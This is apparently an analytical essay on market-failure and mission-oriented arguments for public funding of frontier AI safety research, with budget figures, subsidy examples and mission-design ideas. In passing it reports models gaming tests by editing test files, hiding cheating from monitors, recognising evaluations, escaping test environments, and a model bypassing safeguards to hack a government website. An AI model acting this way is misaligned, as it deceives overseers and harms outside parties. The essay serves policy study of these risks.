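# Market-failure and mission-oriented arguments for government research on frontier AI safety

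## What frontier AI safety research is and who pays for it

Frontier AI safety research aims to make the most capable general-purpose AI systems safe and to measure how safe they are. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems and do much of the safety research. Since 2023 governments have also paid for some of it. Britain has a public body for this, the AI Security Institute, which calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. The American federal government funds many kinds of AI research, including some on safety. Economists and policy scholars disagree about why a government should pay for safety research when the companies have so much money, and their answers lead to different programmes.

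### Alignment research and evaluation research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The British government uses the word "alignment" similarly, and includes methods that keep preventing unsafe behaviour as systems become more capable, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

A company training a model to write software might run each program the model produces against automatic tests and reward the model when the tests pass. The model can earn the same reward by writing a correct program, by writing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by editing the test file. An alignment researcher would reproduce the cheating in a training run, change the reward or the training data, train again, and check whether the cheating has stopped or only become harder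 to spot. Much of the difficulty is in that check. If training penalises a form of cheating that the researcher's monitor detects, the model may shift to a form that the monitor misses, and the monitor's readings would be the same as if the cheating had stopped.

The AI Security Institute lists control as a related but separate subject from alignment. Control research looks for ways to oversee and limit a system's behaviour even if the system is somewhat misaligned.

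Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. For example, the AI Security Institute recently compared the cyber capabilities of leading open and closed models. Developers of open models publish the trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can run and modify the models, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

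The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long it will do any good for a developer to block public use of a closed model's dangerous hacking skill. Once an open model has the same skill, the block no longer helps, because nobody can recall the copies. The estimate is rough because the comparison covers only cyber skills and the gap has changed within a year.

Both lines of work need the frontier models themselves. A training method that stops a small model from cheating on its tests may do nothing for a larger one, which can find shortcuts that the small one never could. A researcher with an ordinary subscription can question a model but cannot retrain it, look at its internal workings, or test it before its release. The British government therefore puts weight on early access. In a Lords debate in June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*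 (2026), a minister said that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, and that this access served to identify risks in advance.

They also need a lot of computing power. An alignment experiment means training a model several times with one thing changed. Evaluating an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools, means running each task many times, since the agent may fail on nine attempts and succeed on the tenth. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing capacity in Britain's public AI research facilities and supercomputing programme. That is more than twenty times the institute's yearly budget, though it shares the machines with other users.

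A government can buy computers, but early access to unreleased models is harder to get because it depends on the institute's collaboration with the companies whose models it tests.

### Who pays in 2026

Of those who pay for frontier AI safety research, the AI Security Institute is the easiest to put a number on. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, a figure that predates the latest increase. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for the institute out of £2 billion for its AI plan. Highways Magazine gives the period of the £2 billion as 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the institute's share would be £60 million a year if spread evenly, which is close to the figure it reports. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million.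 The announcement doesn't give a period, so the yearly amount is unknown, but the total equals half the institute's Spending Review allocation.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, about a fifth of what a national commission had recommended in 2021 for that year ($16 billion). This total covers AI research of every kind, from weather prediction to medical imaging, so it is not comparable with the British institute's £66 million. The closer British counterpart is the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed to AI over 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, roughly six times the institute's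 budget before the October increase.

The best evidence of how much American funding goes to safety is old. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, analysts read the abstracts of a random sample of 500 grants that the National Science Foundation's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022, and sorted them by hand. Between 10% and 15% of the AI money went to what the government calls trustworthy AI, which includes fairness and privacy. Robustness, the category nearest to safety, got about 6%. If the whole federal total were divided the same way today, robustness would receive roughly $200 million a year, but that is a guess based on one directorate's grants and the analysts' reading of them. The figure also overstates spending on safety, because robustness includes worthwhile work on quite different problems from an agent breaking out of a test, such as a computer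 vision model learning spurious patterns from its training data.

Philanthropic money is harder to add up because it often goes into shared funds. The Alignment Project, an international grant programme that the British institute runs, had £27 million for 60 projects in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly, its backers include philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

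CSIS puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the federal research figure for the following fiscal year. Computer Weekly reported that Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, said while questioning ministers about technology spending that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion this year. This is a politician's round number and deserves some caution, but even if the true figure is half that, the companies spend thousands of pounds for every pound in the institute's yearly budget.

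| Who pays | What the money covers | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies worldwide | Their spending as a whole, with no separate figure for safety | About £500bn in 2026, by one peer's estimate | Computer Weekly |
| Private investors, United States | AI of every kind | Over $109bn in 2024 | CSIS |
| Philanthropies, jointly with companies and governments | Alignment grants through one shared fund | £27m in total | Computer Weekly |
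| British government | The AI Security Institute | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
| British government | AI research of every kind | £1.6bn over 2026 to 2030 | UK government |
| American federal government | Non-defence AI research of every kind | About $3.3bn in fiscal 2025 | CSIS |

The table overstates the companies' lead in alignment spending, because most of their money goes on building and selling AI. A company that spends a thousand times more than a government in total need not spend a thousand times more on alignment. But a leading company could match the institute's whole budget with a very small share of its own spending, so a shortage of company money cannot be the reason for public funding.

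Governments and companies also fund some research jointly. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The companies' contribution is nominally up to twice the government's, but model credits cost them less to provide than the list price.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

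Until recently the case for public safety research rested largely on what AI systems might do later. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The article links the new British funding to these events. The website's owners had no say in how carefully OpenAI conducted the training.

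In the Budget of 28 October, the government responded quite directly to the incidents. It confirmed the £120 million and gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes the unit's job as detecting and responding to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. John Healey, the Chancellor, told MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI".

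### Does the reason for paying matter?

Healey's sentence leaves open what the role is. Two families of answer are in use, along with a body of doubt about both.

A market failure occurs when private incentives lead people to produce too much or too little of something, relative to its value to everyone. Research is the textbook case because it partly benefits people who did not pay for it. CSIS applies this argument to AI, saying that even companies that invest heavily will underinvest in work with little short-term return to any one of them, such as research on how models reach their outputs.

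In research policy, a mission is a stated goal around which a government organises and funds public research, usually with a deadline and chosen lines of work.

Government failure is a loss caused by public bodies' incentives or limited knowledge. Critics of directed research worry most about picking winners, a form of government failure in which officials choose particular firms, technologies or research approaches before there is proof that they work.

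Safety research is useful and, by most accounts, companies do too little of it, so a government could justify funding it on either market-failure or mission-oriented grounds. The choice between them matters because it affects which research the government funds. A government correcting a market failure would fund what companies leave undone, while one pursuing a mission would fund what its goal requires.

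If companies already spend heavily on filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, because a scandal would lose them business, a market-failure funder sees little reason to add public money. It would look for work that helps everyone but wins no company a sale, such as a common method for comparing the safety of rival companies' models. A mission funder starts from a goal, for example that by 2030 no AI agent should be able to leave its test environment unnoticed. It lists what the goal requires, including secure test environments, monitoring software and people who can respond, and pays for whatever is missing or progressing too slowly. It may fund this work even if companies are already doing all of it, since a company's assurance about its own test environment is weak evidence that the environment is secure.

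Market-failure funders and mission funders would also stop funding for different reasons. If OpenAI doubled its alignment staff tomorrow, a market-failure funder should consider moving its money elsewhere, because the gap it was filling would have shrunk. A mission funder would want to know whether there had been progress toward the goal, and might well spend more if the new staff had found a promising method.

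Both arguments also require information that officials may not have. Under the market-failure argument, a government has to know what safety research companies leave undone, which means knowing what they do in private, including work they never publish. Under the mission-oriented argument, it has to judge which technical approaches its goal requires and which are likely to succeed, though researchers in the field disagree. Someone who takes government failure seriously will doubt that officials can do either well, and may prefer to pay for results after researchers produce them.

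British ministers have so far drawn on both the market-failure and the mission-oriented arguments. HM Treasury justifies the £120 million by saying that the institute will build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and develop technical standards. Many parties can use these at once, and no company has much reason to supply them alone, so this is close to a market-failure argument, though the Treasury does not use the term. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is closer to the mission-oriented argument when he describes the main political divide, in LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, as one between being passive in the face of AI and actively shaping it in the public interest.

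The institute calls itself a "mission-driven research organisation", but its official mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That task has no endpoint or deadline, so it is a mission more in the everyday sense than in the research-policy sense. If the companies greatly expanded their own testing, the institute should, on a market-failure view, hand over some of its work and move on to whatever they still neglect. On a mission view, it should keep testing for as long as its goal depends on results that the companies did not produce themselves. The reasons ministers gave for the £120 million are compatible with either course.

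## The market-failure case for public safety research

Economists worked out the standard argument for public research funding around 1960. Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, set out much of it in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research often helps people in industries that the researchers never had in mind. A company counts only the benefit it can keep, so it turns down some projects that are well worth their cost to society. Nelson also described a conflict that is hard to escape between society, which benefits most when anyone can use the results, and the company, which profits most when nobody else can.

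Many years later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he judged that many of these points had held up, but that one had not, because companies turned out to be able to patent some results of basic research. He thought this caused problems, because such results do more good in the public domain.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why markets underinvest in research. First, a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. Once someone has found a safer training method, letting a second company use it costs almost nothing, so the best price for society is close to zero, but at that price the discoverer earns almost nothing. Second, the owner of knowledge struggles to charge for it, because buyers can pass it on, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and products that use it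 reveal some of it. Third, research is risky because nobody can predict what a project will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. A big company can run many small projects and let the successes cover the failures, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Knowledge is also hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Arrow concluded that underinvestment is worst in basic research, whose results are used only in other research. Some alignment research is like this. A study of why models learn to cheat on tests may produce nothing to sell, but every later attempt to stop the cheating can draw on it.

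### A worked example

Suppose that spending £x million on a line of safety research produces benefits worth £40√x million to everyone combined. The square root means that returns diminish, so the first million buys £40 million of benefit and the hundredth only about £2 million.

When spending is £x million, an extra £1 million adds about £20/√x million of benefit (the derivative of the total benefit, 40√x). More spending is worthwhile as long as that added benefit exceeds the £1 million it costs, so the best level for society is where 20/√x = 1, or x = 400. Spending £400 million yields £800 million of benefit, a net gain of £400 million.

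If a company decides instead, and captures a fifth of the benefit, its own benefit is 8√x. An extra £1 million of research brings it £4/√x million, so it stops spending where 4/√x = 1, at x = 16. That £16 million of research is worth £160 million to society as a whole, a net gain of £144 million. This is £256 million less than the largest possible net gain, even though the company has chosen the amount that is best for itself.

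An 80% subsidy closes the gap. The company pays 20p of each pound of research, so it keeps spending until 4/√x = 0.2, which again gives x = 400. Taxpayers pay £320 million of the £400 million and the company pays £80 million.

If a company captures a share s of the benefit, an extra unit of spending brings it a benefit of 20s/√x, where x is its total spending, so it spends 400s². The best level for society is 1/s² times that amount, and a subsidy covering a fraction 1 − s of the cost would close the gap.

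| Share the company captures | Company spends unaided | Best level divided by company's level | Net gain to society without a subsidy | Subsidy that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | £400m | 1 | £400m | None |
| Half | £100m | 4 | £300m | 50% |
| A fifth | £16m | 25 | £144m | 80% |
| A tenth | £4m | 100 | £76m | 90% |

The ratio 1/s² follows from the assumption that benefits grow with the square root of spending. If they grew with the fourth root, the best level of spending would be only about nine times what a company capturing a fifth of the benefits would spend, and if they grew with the three-quarters power, it would be 625 times. The subsidy rate of 1 − s doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so a government that knows s can set the rate even if it has little idea how productive the research will be.

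The company in the example could capture so little for several reasons. In AI safety, rivals may copy the result, the harm may fall on outsiders, a competitor may profit from any delay, or buyers may be unable to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A government would respond to each of these problems differently.

### Spillovers to rivals

When a company publishes a better way to stop models from cheating, its rivals can use it the next day. If the company keeps the method secret, its rivals' models go on cheating, and the public has an interest in how all of the models behave. Secrecy also tends not to last. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that advances in robustness and in understanding how models work usually end up influencing practice across the field, even where intellectual property restricts them for a while.

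In an industry of a few large companies, each captures a bigger share of the benefit of its research, which may strengthen its incentive to invest. But Arrow found an effect in the other direction. Leaving copying aside, a monopolist gains less from a cost-cutting invention than an inventor who licenses it to competing firms, because some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making.

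The best market-failure argument for alignment grants is that the research spills over to rivals. A company has less incentive to fund alignment research if its competitors will also benefit, and it has a reason to keep its results secret. Government grants that require researchers to publish address both problems.

### Harm to people outside the transaction

In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked an Australian website whose owners were not OpenAI customers. A company takes harm to outsiders like these into account only to the extent that it expects to pay for it in damages, fines or lost business.

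*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this kind of harm across a whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are his own. Each firm in the model hands computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the agent's score on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it, so it splits the capacity between that task and useful work. Diversion also creates a risk shared by all firms. If agents divert a total capacity of X, a common loss destroys part of the economy's output with probability 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion.

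Market prices restrain the agents up to a point. When they divert more, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable, which pulls some capacity back. The common risk works against this, because a loss would cut the firm's profits while leaving the agent's score untouched. The likelier the loss, the less useful work is worth to the agent compared with cheating. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect each other to do. (There is also an unstable balance at 35%.)

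An owner deciding how much AI capacity to install treats wages and the shared risk as fixed, but owners' combined investment changes both. In Pinter's one-sector illustration, the last unit of capacity the market installs costs 0.200 in units of welfare and brings society only 0.141. The best level of capacity for society is about 14% below what the market installs.

Adding a second sector can reverse this result. In a numerical example, expanding AI capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws the other sector's agents back to useful work and reduces total diversion. A small charge on capacity then helps in one sector and does harm in the other. Officials who knew only that AI agents harm bystanders would not know which sector to charge.

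The part of the model closest to safety research is verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. If all firms verify more and keep the same capacity, useful work expands and wages rise, which undoes some of the improvement. Firms don't necessarily buy too little verification. But in the one-sector model, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. This favours safety work that replaces some expansion of AI capacity over a subsidy for safety work alone.

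The sizes are guesswork, since Pinter based them on parameters that four language models considered plausible. The central values of their twelve responses imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that a common loss has a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. Two of the 36 scenarios that the same language models supplied imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter models firms' capacity and their own checks but not public research, so the results bear on grants only indirectly.

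### Racing between developers

Two companies are about to launch rival products in a market worth £100 million. If they launch together, they split it evenly, and if one launches three months ahead, it takes £80 million. Safety testing takes three months, and a company that skips it expects to lose £20 million to accidents. Each company's profit depends on whether it tests and whether its rival does.

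| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | £50m | £20m |
| Company skips testing | £60m | £30m |

Each company earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and earn £30 million each, when they could have earned £50 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without any copying or harm to outsiders. In this example, the companies bear the whole cost of the accidents themselves.

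Research can help if it makes safety testing faster. Suppose a public project shortens the test to a week, and a week's lead is worth only £60 million of the market. A company that skips the test while its rival tests now earns £60 million less £20 million, or £40 million, which is worse than the £50 million it would earn by testing. Testing is also better if the rival skips. If the public project instead produced a more thorough test that took six months, the companies would race as before, and they would need an agreement or a rule that binds them both.

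Safety work also competes with a company's other uses of its chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines which of those uses should be reduced. In its scenario, a single AI company puts 50% of its computing power into more capable models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The scenario covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but may not cut customers' services over that period by more than 11.5% or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

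The regulator can take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research slows the models' progress and gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also delays the day when the research is finished and its chips can go to customers. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take computing power from customers if their share of it afterwards exceeds 63.5%, and from capability research if their share is below that.

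Taking the extra power from customers, and using more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%. Someone who doubts that safety research is this productive would also reject the result.

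Gan doesn't show that markets fail, either, because the company in the model has no aims of its own and the 12-month limit on delay stands in for its rivals. The model does illustrate that grants alone don't determine who goes without computing power. A government can pay for the researchers, but if they need a frontier company's chips, the company has less computing power for its customers or its other research.

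### Buyers who cannot judge safety

With used cars as his example, George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when only the seller knows their quality.

Suppose that buyers would pay £100 a year for an AI agent they knew to be safe and £60 for one they knew to be unsafe. Half the agents on sale are safe, but nobody outside the companies can tell which, so buyers offer £80 for any of them. A safe agent costs £85 to supply and an unsafe one £50. Suppliers of safe agents lose £5 on each sale and leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe agents remain, so the price falls to £60, and customers who would have paid £100 for a safe agent can no longer buy one.

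An alignment grant does little here. If new research cuts the cost of a safe agent from £85 to £82, careful suppliers still lose money at a price of £80. If it cuts the cost to £75, they can stay in the market, but each would make more by dropping the safety work and selling an unsafe agent at the same price. A test that buyers trust helps more. At £3 per agent, it raises a careful supplier's cost from £85 to £88 but lets them charge £100, and a careless supplier can't pass it.

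Buyers' ignorance is mainly a reason to fund evaluation research and measurement standards. A company can test its own product, but buyers will discount a good result. Rival companies may each prefer the test on which their own models score best. A public body can develop one good method and give it away, much as governments maintain standard weights and measures.

*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), advice to the White House from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar case for American funding. It argues that federal research has the "institutional neutrality, continuity, and classification access" needed to evaluate highly capable systems, and describes the work as a long-term investment with uncertain commercial payoffs. Without access to classified information, a private tester may be unable to design or check tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

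Better measurement is only a partial remedy. A hospital buying an AI agent wants to know whether it leaks patient records. It has less reason to care whether the agent might attack a stranger's website, so even perfect information for the hospital could leave the stranger unprotected. Developers can also train their models to pass a published test, so a public evaluator would have to keep some questions secret and continually write new ones.

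Money for evaluation does help alignment research as well, since so much of the difficulty there lies in checking whether a fix has worked.

### Benefits that cross borders

A method for keeping AI agents under control would protect people in countries that paid nothing for it. Blomquist and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, examine whether AI safety is therefore a global public good, like a stable climate. They argue that companies may underinvest in safety and that governments face the same temptation to let others pay.

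The 40√x example applies to countries too. If x million pounds of research is worth 40√x million to the world and one country receives a twentieth of that benefit, a government serving only its own citizens would spend £1 million, while the best level for the world is still £400 million. This is a good reason for shared funds such as the Alignment Project, to which Britain, Canada and Australia all contribute. The country's share could well be larger than a twentieth, though, if an accident would harm it badly. A state may gain so much from safety that it would pay regardless of what other states do, and Blomquist and colleagues allow for this possibility.

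They also distinguish goods that depend on one breakthrough from goods that depend on the weakest participant. A mathematical method for proving that software behaves correctly would be a breakthrough, so it makes sense to concentrate money on finding one. Monitoring is only as good as it is in the most careless country where companies develop or deploy AI, so it makes sense to spread money for monitoring across those countries.

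The same paper describes several problems with calling safety a "global public good". Research needs chips, money and specialists, which are scarce even if knowledge is not. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may take pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the danger. Companies may invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to share them. States may also keep a safety result to themselves for fear that it will make a rival's AI more capable.

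Blomquist and colleagues present their analysis as a research agenda and do not estimate the global shortfall in safety research. Their paper offers stronger support for the idea that countries should share the cost than for any particular budget.

### Safety work that sells products

Companies already do a lot of safety work for commercial reasons. A business wants a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete its files, and will pay more for one. Public funding for such work may just replace what companies would have spent themselves, though how often this happens would have to be measured.

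Misjudging the share of the benefits that a company captures can be expensive. Suppose officials believe the share is a fifth and offer an 80% subsidy, when the company really captures half. If it spends £x million on research, its benefit from another £1 million is £10/√x million. The subsidy leaves it paying only £0.2 million of that, so it keeps spending until 10/√x = 0.2, or x = 2,500. The research costs £2,500 million and yields £2,000 million, a net loss of £500 million. Without a subsidy, the company would have spent £100 million, and society would have gained £300 million after costs.

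Governments have good reason to be selective about which safety research they fund. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that researchers can separate from improving a model's capabilities, including testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and incident-response procedures. They regard technical alignment research, reliability and methods for overseeing very capable systems as much harder to separate. An official might start with the first list, though some work that is separate from capabilities, such as content filtering, can still be profitable.

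A simple subsidy for safety research may also speed up the development that made safety urgent, because some of the results it pays for can make models more powerful as well as safer.

Still, companies that do some safety research may not do enough. Nelson took basic research in company laboratories as evidence for spending more on such research. If a project is profitable for a company that keeps only part of the benefit, the whole benefit must be well above the cost, and similar projects that fall just short of being profitable are probably worth doing too. Nelson didn't consider this proof, because research projects differ too much from one another for welfare economics to give a conclusive answer.

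Gan cites figures from Anthropic that put safety at about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. Officials can't work out from a total like this how much of the research's benefit the company keeps, so they would have to look at particular lines of work. CNAS usefully suggests favouring research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish. A company may run an excellent study of its own model's failures but keep it private, and a government could then pay an independent team to repeat the study openly.

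### Liability and regulation first

If a company doesn't pay for the harm it causes, the obvious remedy is to make it pay or to forbid the conduct. A research grant seems indirect by comparison. This objection to grants is strong for harm to third parties, because a grant can produce a better safeguard without giving any company a reason to install it.

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (2005), by Adam Jaffe, Richard Newell and Robert Stavins, addresses a similar problem in environmental policy. Polluters don't pay for the damage they do, so they have little reason to adopt cleaner technology. Inventors of cleaner technology can't keep all the benefit, so they invest too little in it even when polluters do pay. A tax on pollution creates demand for cleaner technology but doesn't solve the inventors' problem, and a research subsidy alone may produce technology that nobody buys. The paper concludes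 that a government generally needs a policy for each failure.

In the worked example, suppose that strict liability raises the share of the benefits a company captures from a fifth to a half, because it now saves money whenever it prevents an accident. The company's own spending rises from £16 million to £100 million. Rivals still benefit from what it learns, so its spending remains below the best level of £400 million. A 50% subsidy is now enough to reach that level, at a cost to taxpayers of £200 million instead of £320 million.

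By this reasoning, liability or regulation should come first when the failure is harm to outsiders, and research funding should then cover the remaining spillovers. Pinter's results support this, since extra checking in that model reliably helps only when firms also hold back some capacity. But liability has limits, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Regulators also need research before they can act. For example, a rule that no agent may leave its test environment is hard to enforce if nobody can detect when one has.

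### Which projects?

A government that accepts these arguments still has to decide how much to spend and on what. Arrow doubted that anyone could calculate the right amount in advance. At most, he hoped officials would estimate the returns on past research, then spend more if they were high and less if they were low. He found a study of hybrid corn encouraging. Returns on alignment research would be harder to estimate, because corn has a market price and a harvest that farmers can weigh, while officials would need to know how many accidents the research prevented and what those accidents would have cost.

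Arrow considered choosing which research contracts to award a more serious problem than working out how to pay for them. He suggested starting with a wide variety of studies, because researchers know least about which lines are promising at the start, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. This is sensible for a field as unsettled as alignment, but someone still has to pick the first studies and decide which have failed.

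In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, also of RAND, described how badly this can go. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies competed for American military contracts by building prototypes, which the Army Air Corps then flew. Later they competed with drawings and estimates. The companies were usually too optimistic in these, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals. A government that awards alignment grants on written proposals is in much the same position.

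The formula 40√x assumes that the benefit of safety research depends only on how much is spent. But a government with £400 million could spend it on understanding how models work, containing them or training them differently. If companies capture a fifth of the benefit in each case, the market-failure argument implies the same 80% subsidy for all three, and provides no evidence that any of them will work.

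## The mission case for public safety research

When companies pay for safety research, they also choose its direction, and a flat-rate subsidy leaves that choice to them. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has built a theory of public investment around the idea that innovation has a direction as well as a rate. She argues that economists have focused mainly on the rate.

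### Markets have a direction

Mazzucato set out the theory in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) and *Mission Economy* (2021). She objects that market-failure theory takes markets as given, when governments helped to create many of them. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded work that led to the internet, and public money also paid for GPS. In biotechnology and nanotechnology, she says, private investors mostly put money in once they could see a return.

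A government that corrects one failure at a time therefore lets the companies already in the market decide its direction. Suppose AI companies keep half the benefit of research on content filters, which help to sell products, and a tenth of the benefit of research on how models reach their outputs. If spending £x million on either yields £40√x million in benefits, as in the earlier worked example, companies would spend £100 million on filters and £4 million on understanding models, though society would do best with £400 million on each. After ten years, most safety researchers would specialise in filters, and most of the software and test data would suit filters too. If the government then offered to subsidise research on understanding models, it might find few people able to do it.

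Mazzucato wants the state to name a problem early and invite others to solve it. She calls this "picking the willing". The government funds organisations willing to work towards the goal, through grants, loans and purchases, and expects the successes to make up for the failures. This reduces the problem of picking winners but doesn't remove it, since a government with ten willing applicants and money for four still has to choose.

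Mazzucato also thinks that a state which takes risks like an investor should share in the profits. Around 2009 the American government guaranteed loans of $465 million to Tesla and about $500 million to Solyndra, a solar company that later went bankrupt. The government would have received three million Tesla shares if Tesla had failed to repay. Mazzucato argues that it should have received them if Tesla repaid. Tesla's share price rose from $9 to $90 by 2013, and she says the gain would have covered the Solyndra loss and paid for new investments. But three million shares gaining $81 each come to $243 million, about half of the Solyndra loan.

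A share of the profits is a poor return for governments that fund AI safety research, because a good alignment method may never earn any. Mazzucato also supports attaching conditions to public funding, which suits safety research better. NASA's Apollo contracts, for example, ruled out excess profits. A government that lends researchers or computers to an AI company could ask in return for early access to the company's next model or the results of its internal tests.

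### Does safety research qualify as a mission?

In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Mazzucato wrote that a mission should have, among other things, a clear and measurable goal, a deadline, work for several sectors, and room for many competing solutions. Alignment and evaluation research meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Feature | Moon landing | Alignment research | Evaluation research |
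|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Land a man on the Moon and bring him back | Models reliably do what people intend, which nobody can yet confirm | A stated measurement, such as how well a model can hack |
| Deadline | The end of the 1960s | Possible for a narrower goal | Easy to set for each model, but there is always another model |
| Several sectors | Aerospace, electronics, software, materials, nutrition | Mostly AI companies and universities | AI, cyber security, biology, defence |
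| Many routes | NASA compared several ways of getting there | Many, and researchers disagree about them | Several, though comparisons need a common method |

Alignment does best on the last criterion. Researchers have many ideas, and nobody has shown that any one of them is enough, so a portfolio of approaches makes sense. Evaluation has clearer targets, but the work starts again with every new model, which makes it more like weather forecasting than a Moon landing.

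The narrow range of sectors matters less than it may seem. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* sorts missions into five types and matches them to problems. For a narrow scientific or technical bottleneck, it recommends a "challenge-based" programme, in which an agency funds a set of projects, moves money to those that succeed and may close those that don't. Problems that require many people to change their behaviour need a broader mission involving several ministries.

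Finding a way to detect a cheating model is a narrow bottleneck, but getting every frontier company to use the method is a broader problem. The OECD studied about 100 missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and found that science and innovation bodies had started most of them, that the missions drew almost entirely on science budgets, and that they focused too much on new technology. A science ministry running an alignment mission could easily repeat this pattern, because it can fund a method but usually can't require companies to adopt it.

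### How would anyone know that it was finished?

No single event could show that AI models are aligned in the way that the televised Moon landing of July 1969 showed that NASA had met the goal President Kennedy announced on 25 May 1961. Alignment covers everything a model might do, including in situations that nobody has tested, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can recognise the test. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points to experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. AI models, unlike the Moon, also change from year to year, so even if a programme proved every model of 2026 safe, it would have to assess the models of 2027.

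A mission could aim instead at a smaller claim that outsiders can check. The earlier example was that by 2030 no AI agent should be able to leave its test environment unnoticed. Nobody can test every agent, but an independent team can make 300 attempts to get agents out of a standard environment and count how many the monitors miss. If the monitors missed 1% of escapes, the chance that they would catch all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Catching all 300 would therefore rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The number of attempts needed is about three divided by the miss rate to be excluded, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts.

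The statistics assume that the attempts resemble real escapes. A stronger agent may find a route the team never considered, so the goal has to specify who makes the attempts and what tools they use. A sensible version would use the newest frontier models, pay the testers for every escape the monitors miss, and repeat the tests whenever a company finishes a new model.

Alignment is harder to turn into a checkable goal, but a partial version is possible. A government could pay one team to train hidden aims into some of 50 models and a second team to identify which models have them and what the aims are. Because the government would know the right answers, it could score the second team and set a target, such as correct answers for 45 of the 50 models by a given year. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

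A programme could meet either target and still leave serious risks. Officials would also be tempted to choose a target they expected to hit. But with a goal of this kind, unlike "make AI safe", a mission funder could tell if the programme had failed.

### Who uses the result?

Richard Nelson, whose 1959 paper helped found the market-failure argument, also wrote one of the best-known warnings about missions. *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) asks why a country that could reach the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. Reaching the Moon was mainly an engineering problem, and few people outside the programme had to change what they did. Schools, crime and housing involve people with opposed interests who disagree about what success would be. Little is known about what works in these areas, and even excellent research doesn't settle such disputes.

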